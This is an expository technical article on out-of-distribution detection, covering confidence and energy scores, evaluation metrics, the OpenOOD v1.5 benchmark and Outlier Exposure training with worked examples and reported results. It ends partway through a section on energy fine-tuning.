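# Training neural networks to detect unfamiliar inputs: Outlier Exposure, PixMix and related methods

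## What it means to detect an unfamiliar input, and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model has learned. Most work on it concerns image classifiers. For example, a network might sort small photographs into ten types of object, including airplanes, birds and trucks. Given a photograph of an apple, the network still assigns it to one of the ten types because it has no other possible output, and it may give that type a probability of 99%.

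*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the closed-set assumption, under which developers train a model as if every later input will come from the same distribution as the training data. Deployed systems also receive inputs from outside that distribution. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) gives unknown diseases and failing sensors as examples. A system that recognizes such inputs can pass them to a person or fall back on a more cautious policy.

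Several research fields study nearly the same problem under different names. Novelty detection treats all the training data as one normal class. In anomaly detection, the training data may contain a few abnormal examples. Open-set recognition usually trains on some classes of a dataset and tests on the rest, while OOD detection usually takes its test outliers from other datasets. Salehi and colleagues note that authors often use the names interchangeably, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, regard OOD detection and open-set recognition as having the same goal but separate benchmarks.

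### Logits, confidence and familiarity scores

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers for an input $x$, called logits: $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the largest of $K$ probabilities is at least $1/K$. A ten-class network's confidence is therefore at least 10%, even when the image is pure noise.

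The simplest detector reads confidence as a sign of familiarity. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced this score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_y \, p(y \mid x)$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) works to the extent that a network gives lower confidence to outliers than to familiar inputs. The same authors warned that the probability misleads when taken at face value, because wrong predictions and outliers can also receive high confidence. The MSP is more useful for ranking inputs than for estimating the chance that a single answer is right.

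Softmax also discards information. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, since only the differences between logits matter. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall level:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, set to 1 in the examples below. Low energy means a familiar input, so authors often report $-E(x)$, which rises with familiarity. The negative energy is 2.41 for the logits 2, 1 and 0, and 12.41 for the logits 12, 11 and 10.

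Liu and colleagues compare two photographs scored by a network with ten classes. A photograph from one of those classes received a confidence of 1.0, and an outlier, a photograph of a house number, received 0.99. Their negative energies were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. The gap in confidence is smaller because, at $T = 1$, the logarithm of the MSP equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, so adding the two terms cancels part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. One chosen pair cannot show how often this matters, and on the same ten classes Zhang and colleagues later found that the two scores performed almost equally well.

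To turn a score into a decision, an engineer picks a threshold $\lambda$. The detector accepts inputs whose familiarity score is at least $\lambda$ and flags the rest. Some papers flip the sign and use a strangeness score instead, which only reverses the comparison.

Both scores work on a network that is already trained. Such methods are called post-hoc, and they usually don't change the predicted classes or, therefore, the accuracy. Training methods change the network itself, through a different loss, altered training images or auxiliary outliers, which are examples from outside the known classes used only for training. Outlier Exposure, for instance, trains a network to give low confidence on collected outliers. A network trained this way still needs a score at test time, often the MSP, so a published result usually reflects both the training method and the score. Energy can be used for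 either purpose, since Liu and colleagues also built it into a training loss.

### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input belongs to one of the model's known classes and resembles its training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of those classes. Whether an input is ID or OOD therefore depends on the model's classes as well as the input. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals but ID for a classifier that has a class for cars.

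A covariate shift changes how an input looks without changing its class, as with blur, sensor noise or a switch from photographs to drawings. A blurred dog is still a dog, so a detector on an animal classifier should accept it but flag a photo of a car. A detector that reacts to any unusual pixels will tend to flag both. Standard tests leave out covariate-shifted inputs, while full-spectrum detection counts them as in-distribution and penalizes a detector for rejecting them.

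Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution as OOD when almost all of its probability mass lies where the training distribution has almost none, considering images and labels jointly. Read strictly, this definition would make heavily blurred dogs OOD for any model whose training data contained no such blur. In practice, they decide by label alone. They argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown, and that rejecting the image discards a prediction that may be correct.

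Still, a warning on a shifted image would often have been justified, because the standard ImageNet network in their tests classified 76% of ordinary test images correctly but only 54% in the full-spectrum setting. But such a warning concerns an unreliable answer, which is a different problem from the right answer being missing from the network's list of classes, and a system may need to respond differently to each.

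Outliers also vary in how hard they are to detect. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near-OOD inputs as closer to the ID classes in meaning or appearance than far-OOD inputs, which clearly differ from the training data. For a classifier of ten everyday objects, photographs of bottles and apples are near-OOD, and handwritten digits are far-OOD.

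This judgment is hard to make with a thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sort the outlier sets for their largest benchmarks by how well existing detectors detect them. Detectors therefore score lower on near-OOD inputs in those benchmarks partly because those inputs were chosen for being hard to detect. Outliers that are closer in content can also be easier to detect. On a benchmark with 100 classes and groups chosen by content, the MSP detected the near outliers slightly better than the far ones.

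Mislabelling a familiar class as unfamiliar can spoil a result. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (July 2026) examines what happens when an evaluator picks a class that resembles the others and labels it OOD, overlooking that the model trained on it. Under that labelling, a document classifier scored 0.326 on AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5. When the class was left out of training, the score rose to 0.911. The first score came from a faulty test, since the model was right to treat the class as familiar.

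### Ranking and error rates

Suppose a detector uses the MSP, and four ID inputs receive confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. Three outliers receive 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40. The most common summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen outlier looks more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen ID input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) writes it out for a score $S$ that rises with strangeness, with half credit for ties:

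$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S_{\mathrm{OOD}} > S_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_{\mathrm{OOD}} = S_{\mathrm{ID}})$$

The three outliers and four ID inputs form 12 pairs. The outliers at 0.40 and 0.50 fall below all four ID inputs, which gives eight correct pairs. The outlier at 0.90 falls below 0.99 and 0.95 but above 0.80 and 0.60, which gives two more. The AUROC is therefore 10/12, or 83%, whereas random scores would give 50% on average. AUROC requires no threshold, and it doesn't change if one group grows while the distribution of its scores stays the same.

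The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on the ratio of outliers to ID inputs. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that are flagged. A common way to compute the area is average precision, which ranks the inputs from least to most confident, measures the precision at each outlier, and averages the results. In the example, the outliers rank first, second and fifth, with precisions of 1, 1 and 3/5, so the AUPR is 87%. If there were 40 ID inputs with the same spread of scores, 20 of them would rank before the last outlier. The precision there would drop to 3/23 and the AUPR to 71%, while the AUROC would stay at 83%.

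When outliers are the positive class, a detector that guesses at random has an AUPR about equal to the share of outliers in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five ID inputs, so their baseline is roughly 17%. AUPR also depends on which group counts as positive. For the MSP on ten-class networks, Hendrycks and colleagues treated outliers as positive and reported an average AUPR of 59.2%, while Liu and colleagues treated ID inputs as positive and reported 97.9%. The AUROCs were close, at 89.3% and 90.9%. The test sets differed, but most of the gap in AUPR probably comes from the choice of positive class and the ratio of outliers to ID inputs. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, computes AUPR once with each group as positive.

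### Two meanings of FPR95

A deployed detector runs at a single threshold. The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) measures performance at one such threshold, and lower values are better. Two definitions of FPR95 are in use.

Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of outliers and count the ID inputs wrongly flagged as outliers. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a later variant of Outlier Exposure, instead sets the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs and counts the outliers wrongly accepted.

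The example has so few inputs that reaching 95% requires all of them. To catch all three outliers, the detector must flag everything scoring 0.90 or below, which wrongly flags two of the four ID inputs, those at 0.80 and 0.60. To accept all four ID inputs, it must accept everything scoring 0.60 or above, which lets through one of the three outliers, the one at 0.90. The same scores therefore give an FPR95 of 50% under the 2018 definition and 33% under the other.

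Neither convention is standard. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on systems that learn by trial and error, fixes the share of anomalies caught. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* and Liu and colleagues fix the share of ID inputs accepted. *OpenMIBOOD* mixes the terms of both conventions by naming outliers as the positive class but measuring the rate when the detector classifies 95% of ID data correctly.

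It is unclear which convention the FPR95 figures in *AOE* follow. Wan and colleagues cite the 2018 setting but define the metric the other way round. Their AUROC figures for the MSP also match, to two decimal places, those of Zhang and colleagues, who treat outliers as positive.

In practice, an engineer can use ID data alone to set a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. To guarantee that the threshold catches 95% of outliers, the engineer needs a sample of outliers like those the system will encounter, and those are usually unknown. The 2018 definition suits settings where missing an outlier has serious consequences and the engineer wants to know how many false alarms will result from catching 95% of them.

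### Accuracy, corruption and calibration

A training method can improve detection but make the network worse at classification, so researchers also report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered ID test inputs that the network classifies correctly.

The mean corruption error (mCE) measures how well a network classifies inputs under covariate shift. In its simplest form, it is the classification error averaged over a set of corruptions and severities, so lower is better. ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the ImageNet test images, has 15 types of corruption at five severities each. A network with a low mCE can still be poor at detecting outliers, because mCE is computed without them.

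Calibration concerns whether confidence matches accuracy. Among answers given with 80% confidence, a calibrated network gets 80% right. Hendrycks and colleagues measure the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error by sorting $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_b$ of similar confidence, about 100 predictions to a bin:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_i) - \mathrm{conf}(B_i)\bigr)^2}$$

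Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of correct predictions in a bin and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence. Suppose half the predictions have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy. The RMS error is then about 14%, higher than the plain average gap of 10%, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight.

Calibration and ranking are separate properties. Halving every confidence in the earlier example would leave the AUROC at 83% but greatly change the calibration error. Calibration error also depends on the mix of inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues tested on equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, and counted every answer on an outlier as wrong because its true class is not on the list. Under that rule, even a ten-class network that spreads its probability evenly over all classes is 10 percentage points too confident on each outlier. Their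 calibration figures are therefore not comparable with figures from ID inputs alone.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

For years, nearly every paper chose its own test outliers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some authors had tuned their methods on the test outliers. OpenOOD v1.5 specifies four in-distribution datasets and the outliers that go with each.

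| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Auxiliary outliers for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | none |

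CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small color photographs in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, and ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 of those classes. The outlier datasets include MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and Places365 (scenes). They also include SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images.

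The central rule is that training outliers and test outliers share no categories. Otherwise, a network could learn the test categories as one more class, and the test would measure ordinary supervised classification. The first version of OpenOOD did not follow this rule. TIN-597 contains the 800 ImageNet-1K categories outside Tiny ImageNet, minus 203 that were related to CIFAR classes. The benchmark has no track for training with outliers at ImageNet-1K scale because its developers could not find suitable outliers that avoided the test categories. Tuning uses a separate set of validation outliers with its own categories.

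The rule applies to categories and does not guarantee that the images look different. TIN-597 and the Tiny ImageNet test images both come from ImageNet, and the authors think this resemblance helps Outlier Exposure on near-OOD inputs.

Researchers including Wan et al. and Genç et al. were still using the protocol in 2026. That July, *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) strengthened the case for it by reporting that one photograph of an igloo in an older set of ImageNet outliers was also in the ImageNet validation set. The paper also compared images by their similarity to a gallery of ImageNet photographs. A threshold that kept 95% of held-out ImageNet images also kept between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in the four older outlier sources. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves two of those sources, SUN and Places, out of its ImageNet tests but keeps the other two, iNaturalist and Textures, in its far-OOD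 group.

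## Outlier Exposure: training for low confidence on collected outliers

Ordinary training teaches a classifier to give high probability to the correct class of each training image, and its confidence on unfamiliar inputs is a side effect. Outlier Exposure (OE), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains that confidence directly. During training, the network also sees a collection of auxiliary outliers, on which the loss is lowest when every class receives the same probability. OE doesn't need the outliers at test time and adds no outputs to the network.

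### The objective and one training step

For a classifier with $K$ classes, OE minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\bigl[-\log p(y \mid x)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}^{\mathrm{OE}}}\bigl[H(\mathcal{U}; p(\cdot \mid x'))\bigr]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on ID data. The second is an average over the auxiliary outliers $x'$, which need no labels. It uses the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ to the network's prediction:

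$$H(\mathcal{U}; p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p(i \mid x')$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count in the loss. A uniform target suits the MSP because a uniform prediction has the lowest possible MSP, $1/K$. If some classes are much more common than others, the target could be the class frequencies instead, but Hendrycks and colleagues found the uniform target good enough on their datasets.

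Each training step uses one batch of labelled ID images and one of outliers, and the same network processes both. The total loss is the average classification loss on the ID batch plus $\lambda$ times the average uniform cross-entropy on the outlier batch. A single gradient step on this total updates the weights. Because both terms depend on the same weights, a change that flattens predictions on outliers can also worsen predictions on ID images. When it does, the classification loss rises and counteracts the change.

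The uniform target is older than OE. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) penalized the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction on outliers. That divergence equals $H(\mathcal{U}; p) - \log K$, and $\log K is a constant, so its gradients are identical to those of $H(\mathcal{U}; p)$. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) derived the same loss in the same year as OE and named it the Entropic Open-Set loss. Hendrycks and colleagues also credit de Vries and colleagues (2016), Subramanya and colleagues (2017), Malinin and Gales (2018) and Bevandić and colleagues (2018) with training for lower confidence on anomalous inputs. According to Salehi and colleagues, separate fields published versions of the idea as new, including one called background modeling.

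The 2018 OE paper differs from the work of Lee and colleagues mainly in where the training outliers come from and whether the method is tuned on test outliers. Lee and colleagues considered the space of possible outliers too large to sample, so they trained a second network to generate images at the edge of the ID data. They also tuned their settings separately for each test set, using 1,000 images from that set. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded large, varied datasets instead and kept the test outliers out of both training and tuning.

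### The gradient on each logit

The effect of the outlier loss is easiest to see in terms of the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$. Since $\log p(i \mid x') = f_i - \log \sum_j e^{f_j}$, the loss becomes

$$H(\mathcal{U}; p) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $f_i$ is $e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, which is the probability $p_i$. The derivative of the second is $1/K$. Therefore

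$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial f_i} = p_i - \frac{1}{K}$$

Gradient descent moves against this quantity, so it lowers the logit of every class whose probability is above $1/K$ and raises the rest, stopping only when all the probabilities are equal. On an ID image, the corresponding gradient is $p_i - 1$ for the correct class and $p_i$ for every other class. OE therefore treats an outlier like a training example whose label is spread evenly over the classes.

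An outlier with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has a loss of 1.408, compared with a minimum of $\log 3 = 1.099$. The table shows one step of size 1 applied directly to the logits.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Gradient | 0.332 | −0.089 | −0.243 |
| Logit after the step | 1.668 | 1.089 | 0.243 |
| Probability after the step | 0.555 | 0.311 | 0.134 |

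The loss falls to 1.256. In real training, an update changes the weights, which in turn change the logits, and $\lambda$ scales the gradient. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the same step on the logits would lower the top probability to 0.61 instead of 0.555.

The loss produces the largest gradients for outliers that the network classifies confidently. In a ten-class network, the gradient on the top logit is 0.89 for an outlier with a top probability of 0.99, but only 0.01 for one with a top probability of 0.11. The gradients on an outlier's logits add up to zero, so a gradient step on the logits leaves their average unchanged. In a three-class network, logits of 5, 5 and 5 give the same loss as 0, 0 and 0, which matters for scores such as energy that depend on the overall level of the logits.

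The loss can also serve as a score at test time. Suppose two inputs receive the probabilities (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). Their MSPs are equal, but $H(\mathcal{U}; p)$ is 1.16 for the first and 2.00 for the second, because the second gives one class a probability of only 0.01. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the MSP with this score on their OE networks, the average AUROC rose from 92.18% to 95.45% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and from 97.81% to 97.92% on CIFAR-10.

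### Why low confidence can carry over to other outliers

The training objective covers only the collected outliers. Whether the network is also unsure about new kinds of outliers depends on how it generalizes, and no theorem guarantees that it will be. Some mechanisms could plausibly make it unsure, and Dhamija and colleagues measured one of them.

The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, the numbers produced by the previous layer. If the last layer has no bias terms, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero, so the prediction is uniform. A network can therefore reduce the outlier loss by producing a small feature vector for any input that lacks the features of a known class, regardless of what kind of outlier it is. A long feature vector can also produce equal logits if it points in the right direction.

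Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. Ordinary training already produced shorter feature vectors for unseen unknowns than for digits, with average lengths of 32.3 and 94.9. After training with the uniform loss on handwritten letters, the averages were 1.5 and 50.1, so the ratio rose from about 3 to 33. At a threshold that accepted 1% of characters from Devanagari, a script absent from training, the network accepted and correctly classified 7.8% of digits after ordinary training and 95.8% after training with the uniform loss.

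These measurements fit the familiarity hypothesis of Dietterich and Guyer (2022). *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) summarizes it as the idea that existing models recognize unknown inputs mainly by the absence of familiar features, and much less by detecting new ones. If so, OE may work by increasing the evidence a network needs before it becomes confident in a class. But missing features are probably only part of the signal. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that small weights in a trained classifier suppress features that could separate known from unknown classes, and its detector improved when it used that information too.

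Another explanation is where the outliers lie in the input space. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on two clusters of points in a plane, inside a square running from −50 to 50 on each side. When they scattered 100 outliers over the whole square, the network stayed overconfident in regions near the clusters. When they drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, confidence was high only at the clusters. Low confidence around the edge of the known data had spread outward, even into the area with no outliers. An image has thousands of dimensions, so this two-dimensional result is at best suggestive for images.

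With real images, low confidence on the training outliers does not always spread to other outliers. Lee and colleagues trained a house-number classifier on SVHN with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, outlier training raised the share of Tiny ImageNet images it detected from 49.0% to 100.0%, although it had trained on none of them. They then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN house numbers as outliers. Its detection of house numbers rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but its detection of Tiny ImageNet fell from 13.6% to 9.9%. This second network can achieve a low outlier loss by recognizing digits, which most photographs don't contain.

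Dhamija and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Training with letters as outliers protected their digit classifier against CIFAR photographs, but training with CIFAR photographs did not protect it against letters. Color photographs differ so much from white digits on black that the network can tell them apart without learning what defines a digit. House numbers are themselves photographs, which probably explains why natural images work better as outliers for an SVHN classifier. House numbers can also be useful as training outliers. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), they improved the detection of Tiny ImageNet over training without outliers, though less than outliers closer to the known classes did.

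### When an easy cue separates the two sources

The failures above are examples of a more general problem. ID data and auxiliary outliers usually come from different sources, which differ in ways unrelated to the classes. If any such difference is easy to detect, the network can learn to flatten its predictions based on it. The outlier loss then falls close to its minimum, and you can't tell from the training curves that the network has learned the wrong distinction.

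A classifier that sorts questions by topic might be trained with encyclopedia sentences as outliers. If every question ends in a question mark and no outlier does, the network can minimize the outlier term of the loss by giving uniform predictions whenever the mark is missing. This would not teach it to lower its confidence on a question about a topic outside its classes, because that question also ends in a question mark.

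Hendrycks and colleagues ran into this problem with text. Their outliers were Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2, and detection was considerably weaker without preprocessing, which they attributed to easy cues that reveal the text's source. To remove these cues for classifiers, they split the articles into single sentences and filtered out those of low quality. For a character-level model, they lowercased the outliers and deleted characters that never occur in the ID text. The same problem occurs with images, where a network trained with noisy copies of ID images as outliers simply learned to recognize the noise.

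Such cleaning removes only the cues an engineer has thought of. Testing on outliers from sources not used in training is a more reliable check, because a cue specific to one source is unlikely to appear in all of them.

### The 2018 image and text experiments

For most image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a Wide Residual Network, a common image classifier, without OE. They then fine-tuned a copy with OE for 10 epochs (passes through the ID data). For the Places365 scene photographs, they fine-tuned an existing ResNet-18 for 5 epochs, with 512 outliers at each step. They trained the text classifiers, which were small recurrent networks, for 5 epochs and fine-tuned them for 2.

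The outliers for SVHN and the CIFAR datasets came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Since fine-tuning was short, the networks often saw only about 1% of that collection. The outliers for Tiny ImageNet and Places365 had to be larger pictures, so they came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, after the ImageNet-1K images were removed. The value of $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. The researchers chose it without looking at the test outliers, using validation outliers made from uniform noise and from altered ID images, for example by shuffling patches or averaging two pictures. They wanted a value that barely affected classification accuracy.

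The table gives averages over all test outliers and 10 runs, with the MSP as the score. False alarms are ID inputs wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of image outliers or 90% of text outliers.

| ID dataset | AUROC before OE | AUROC after OE | False alarms before OE | False alarms after OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
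| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts by topic) | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC (questions by type) | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST (film reviews by sentiment) | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The gains varied widely between test sets. Three of the eight sets for CIFAR-100 contained artificial images (two kinds of random noise, and computer-generated blobs). Mean AUROC rose from 73.1% to 95.3% on those three and from 73.1% to 83.5% on the other five, so artificial images account for much of the average gain. AUROC barely improved in the hardest cases. It rose from 75.4% to 75.7% for the CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 images as test outliers, and from 61.5% to 63.1% for the Places365 network tested on 69 further categories of scene, where the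 false-alarm rate stayed above 87%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also separated training outliers from test outliers less strictly than the later benchmark OpenOOD v1.5 does. They removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but a collection that broad probably still contained other pictures of the same kinds of object. That overlap may account for some of the rise from 87.9% to 93.3% for CIFAR-100 outliers on the CIFAR-10 network. It can't explain the SVHN results, where a network exposed to natural images became better at flagging emojis and photographed letters.

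Fine-tuning with OE saved time and memory, but training with OE from scratch worked better. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network misclassified 5.16% of ID test images, the fine-tuned network 5.27%, and the network trained with OE from scratch 4.26%. The false alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% with fine-tuning and to 6.15% with training from scratch.

OE also improved DeVries and Taylor's (2018) detector, which uses an extra classifier output instead of the MSP to estimate confidence in each answer. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained this output to be low on outliers, the detector's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.9% to 93.7%.

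*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious drawback. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the TIN-597 outliers from OpenOOD. Detection improved on most of the test sets, but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look unlike the training outliers. The network also became worse at classifying ID images, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on images with a covariate shift, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to training the network to be highly uncertain on a large and varied set of inputs. A blurred truck may resemble those inputs more than it resembles the clean trucks the network learned from.

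They also object to the method's premise. Low confidence in an OE network still reflects uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, rather than whether it belongs to any of them. A photograph containing both a cat and a dog can receive low confidence although both are known classes. OE narrows this difference for inputs like the auxiliary outliers, because the network learns to give them low confidence on the grounds that they belong to no known class. The objection is stronger for outliers unlike any in the collection, and the MNIST result supports it.

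### Density models and language models

Some detectors use a density model instead of a classifier. A density model estimates how probable an entire image is under the training distribution, and the obvious way to detect outliers with one is to flag improbable images. Hendrycks and colleagues tested PixelCNN++, a network that predicts an image pixel by pixel, after training it on CIFAR-10. They scored how unusual each image was by its negative log-likelihood in bits per pixel.

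The detector did far worse than guessing on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. Its AUROC was 15.8%, which means that when a random SVHN image was paired with a random CIFAR-10 test image, the model assigned the SVHN image a higher likelihood about 84% of the time.

A density model has no classes over which to spread a uniform prediction, so OE needs a different loss here. Hendrycks and colleagues compared an ID image with an outlier and required a gap between them. With $\mathrm{nll}$ for the negative log-likelihood and $n$ for the number of pixels, the loss for a pair is

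$$\max\{0,\; n + \mathrm{nll}(x_{\mathrm{in}}) - \mathrm{nll}(x_{\mathrm{out}})\}$$

Suppose the model encodes the ID image at 3 bits per pixel and the outlier at 2, which is the wrong order. The loss is then $1 + 3 - 2 = 2$ for every pixel. If the ID image stays at 3, the loss reaches zero once the outlier is at 4 bits per pixel or more. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values.

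After two epochs of fine-tuning, AUROC rose from 15.8% to 75.8% on SVHN and from 65.8% to 83.7% on average over eight test sets. But to catch 95% of SVHN images, the detector still had to flag 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 68.5%. The classifier with OE reached AUROCs of 98.4% on SVHN and 93.3% on CIFAR-100.

Li and colleagues draw a distinction that makes the order of house numbers and CIFAR images less strange. A density model estimates $p(x)$, the probability of an input under the ID distribution. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is an outlier depends on the ratio of its probability among outliers to its probability among ID inputs, and $p(x)$ gives only the second. In their one-dimensional example, ID values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and outliers follow an identical curve centered on 2. The exact ID model scores values as more unusual the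 farther they are from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 86%. A badly wrong model, centered far below zero, scores larger values as more unusual, and its AUROC approaches 92%, the best possible. A better model of the training data can therefore be a worse detector. The margin loss helps because it adds information about the probability among outliers, though only from one collection of them.

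Newer density models have not removed the problem. Li and colleagues scored images with a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The model detected iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on pictures of textures. When they added noise to these pictures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

Language models also estimate probability, but through a softmax over the next word or character, so they too can be trained toward the uniform target. Hendrycks and colleagues trained recurrent language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English, and fine-tuned them for 5 epochs with WikiText-2 as the outlier text. The models learned to predict the next token as usual on ID text and to give every token the same probability on outlier text. The strangeness score was the average number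 of bits per word or character. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, text that gets uniform predictions scores 13.3 bits per word, whereas text predicted correctly and confidently scores close to zero.

The test outliers were emails, blogs, reviews and other web text, in passages of 70 words or 150 characters. AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2% for the word model and from 77.5% to 86.3% for the character model. At a threshold that caught 90% of outliers, the false-alarm rate fell from 48.5% to about 1% for the word model, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for the character model, which remained unusable at that threshold.

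### Calibration when some inputs are outliers

Engineers usually correct an overconfident classifier with temperature tuning, which divides all logits by one number $T$, chosen to fit the probabilities to held-out ID examples. This does little for outliers because the same $T$ applies to every input. A value large enough to produce low confidence on outliers would also lower confidence too much on the images the network classifies correctly.

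OE changes the logits on outliers separately from those on ID inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues applied temperature tuning to networks with and without OE and tested both on an equal mix of ID inputs and outliers. OE reduced the RMS calibration error from 22.3% to 4.8% on SVHN, from 19.4% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10, from 14.7% to 8.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 12.0% to 6.9% on Tiny ImageNet.

Part of the remaining error comes from the softmax, which keeps confidence at or above $1/K$. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore stretched the scale so that it begins at zero:

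$$\hat{p} = \frac{p - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

With ten classes, a confidence of 10% becomes 0, and 90% becomes 88.9%. This rescaling lowered the error of the CIFAR-10 network with OE to 6.7%. Without OE, it reduced the error only from 19.4% to 17.8%, because the network still gave outliers confidence far above the minimum. All these error rates are for inputs that are half outliers, and a system that rarely receives outliers would gain much less.

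## Other training losses: energy margins, an extra class, softened labels and logit normalization

The OE loss does not constrain the overall level of an outlier's logits, so the energy score can rank outliers incorrectly. In a three-class network, an outlier with logits of 5, 5 and 5 has the lowest possible OE loss and a negative energy of 6.10. A familiar photograph with logits of 5, 0 and 0 has a negative energy of 5.01, so the energy score ranks the outlier as more familiar than the photograph. The MSP ranks them correctly, with 33% for the outlier and 99% for the photograph.

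### Energy fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues train the level directly. They fine-tune a finished classifier on its usual loss plus $\lambda$ times an energy loss with two squared hinge terms:

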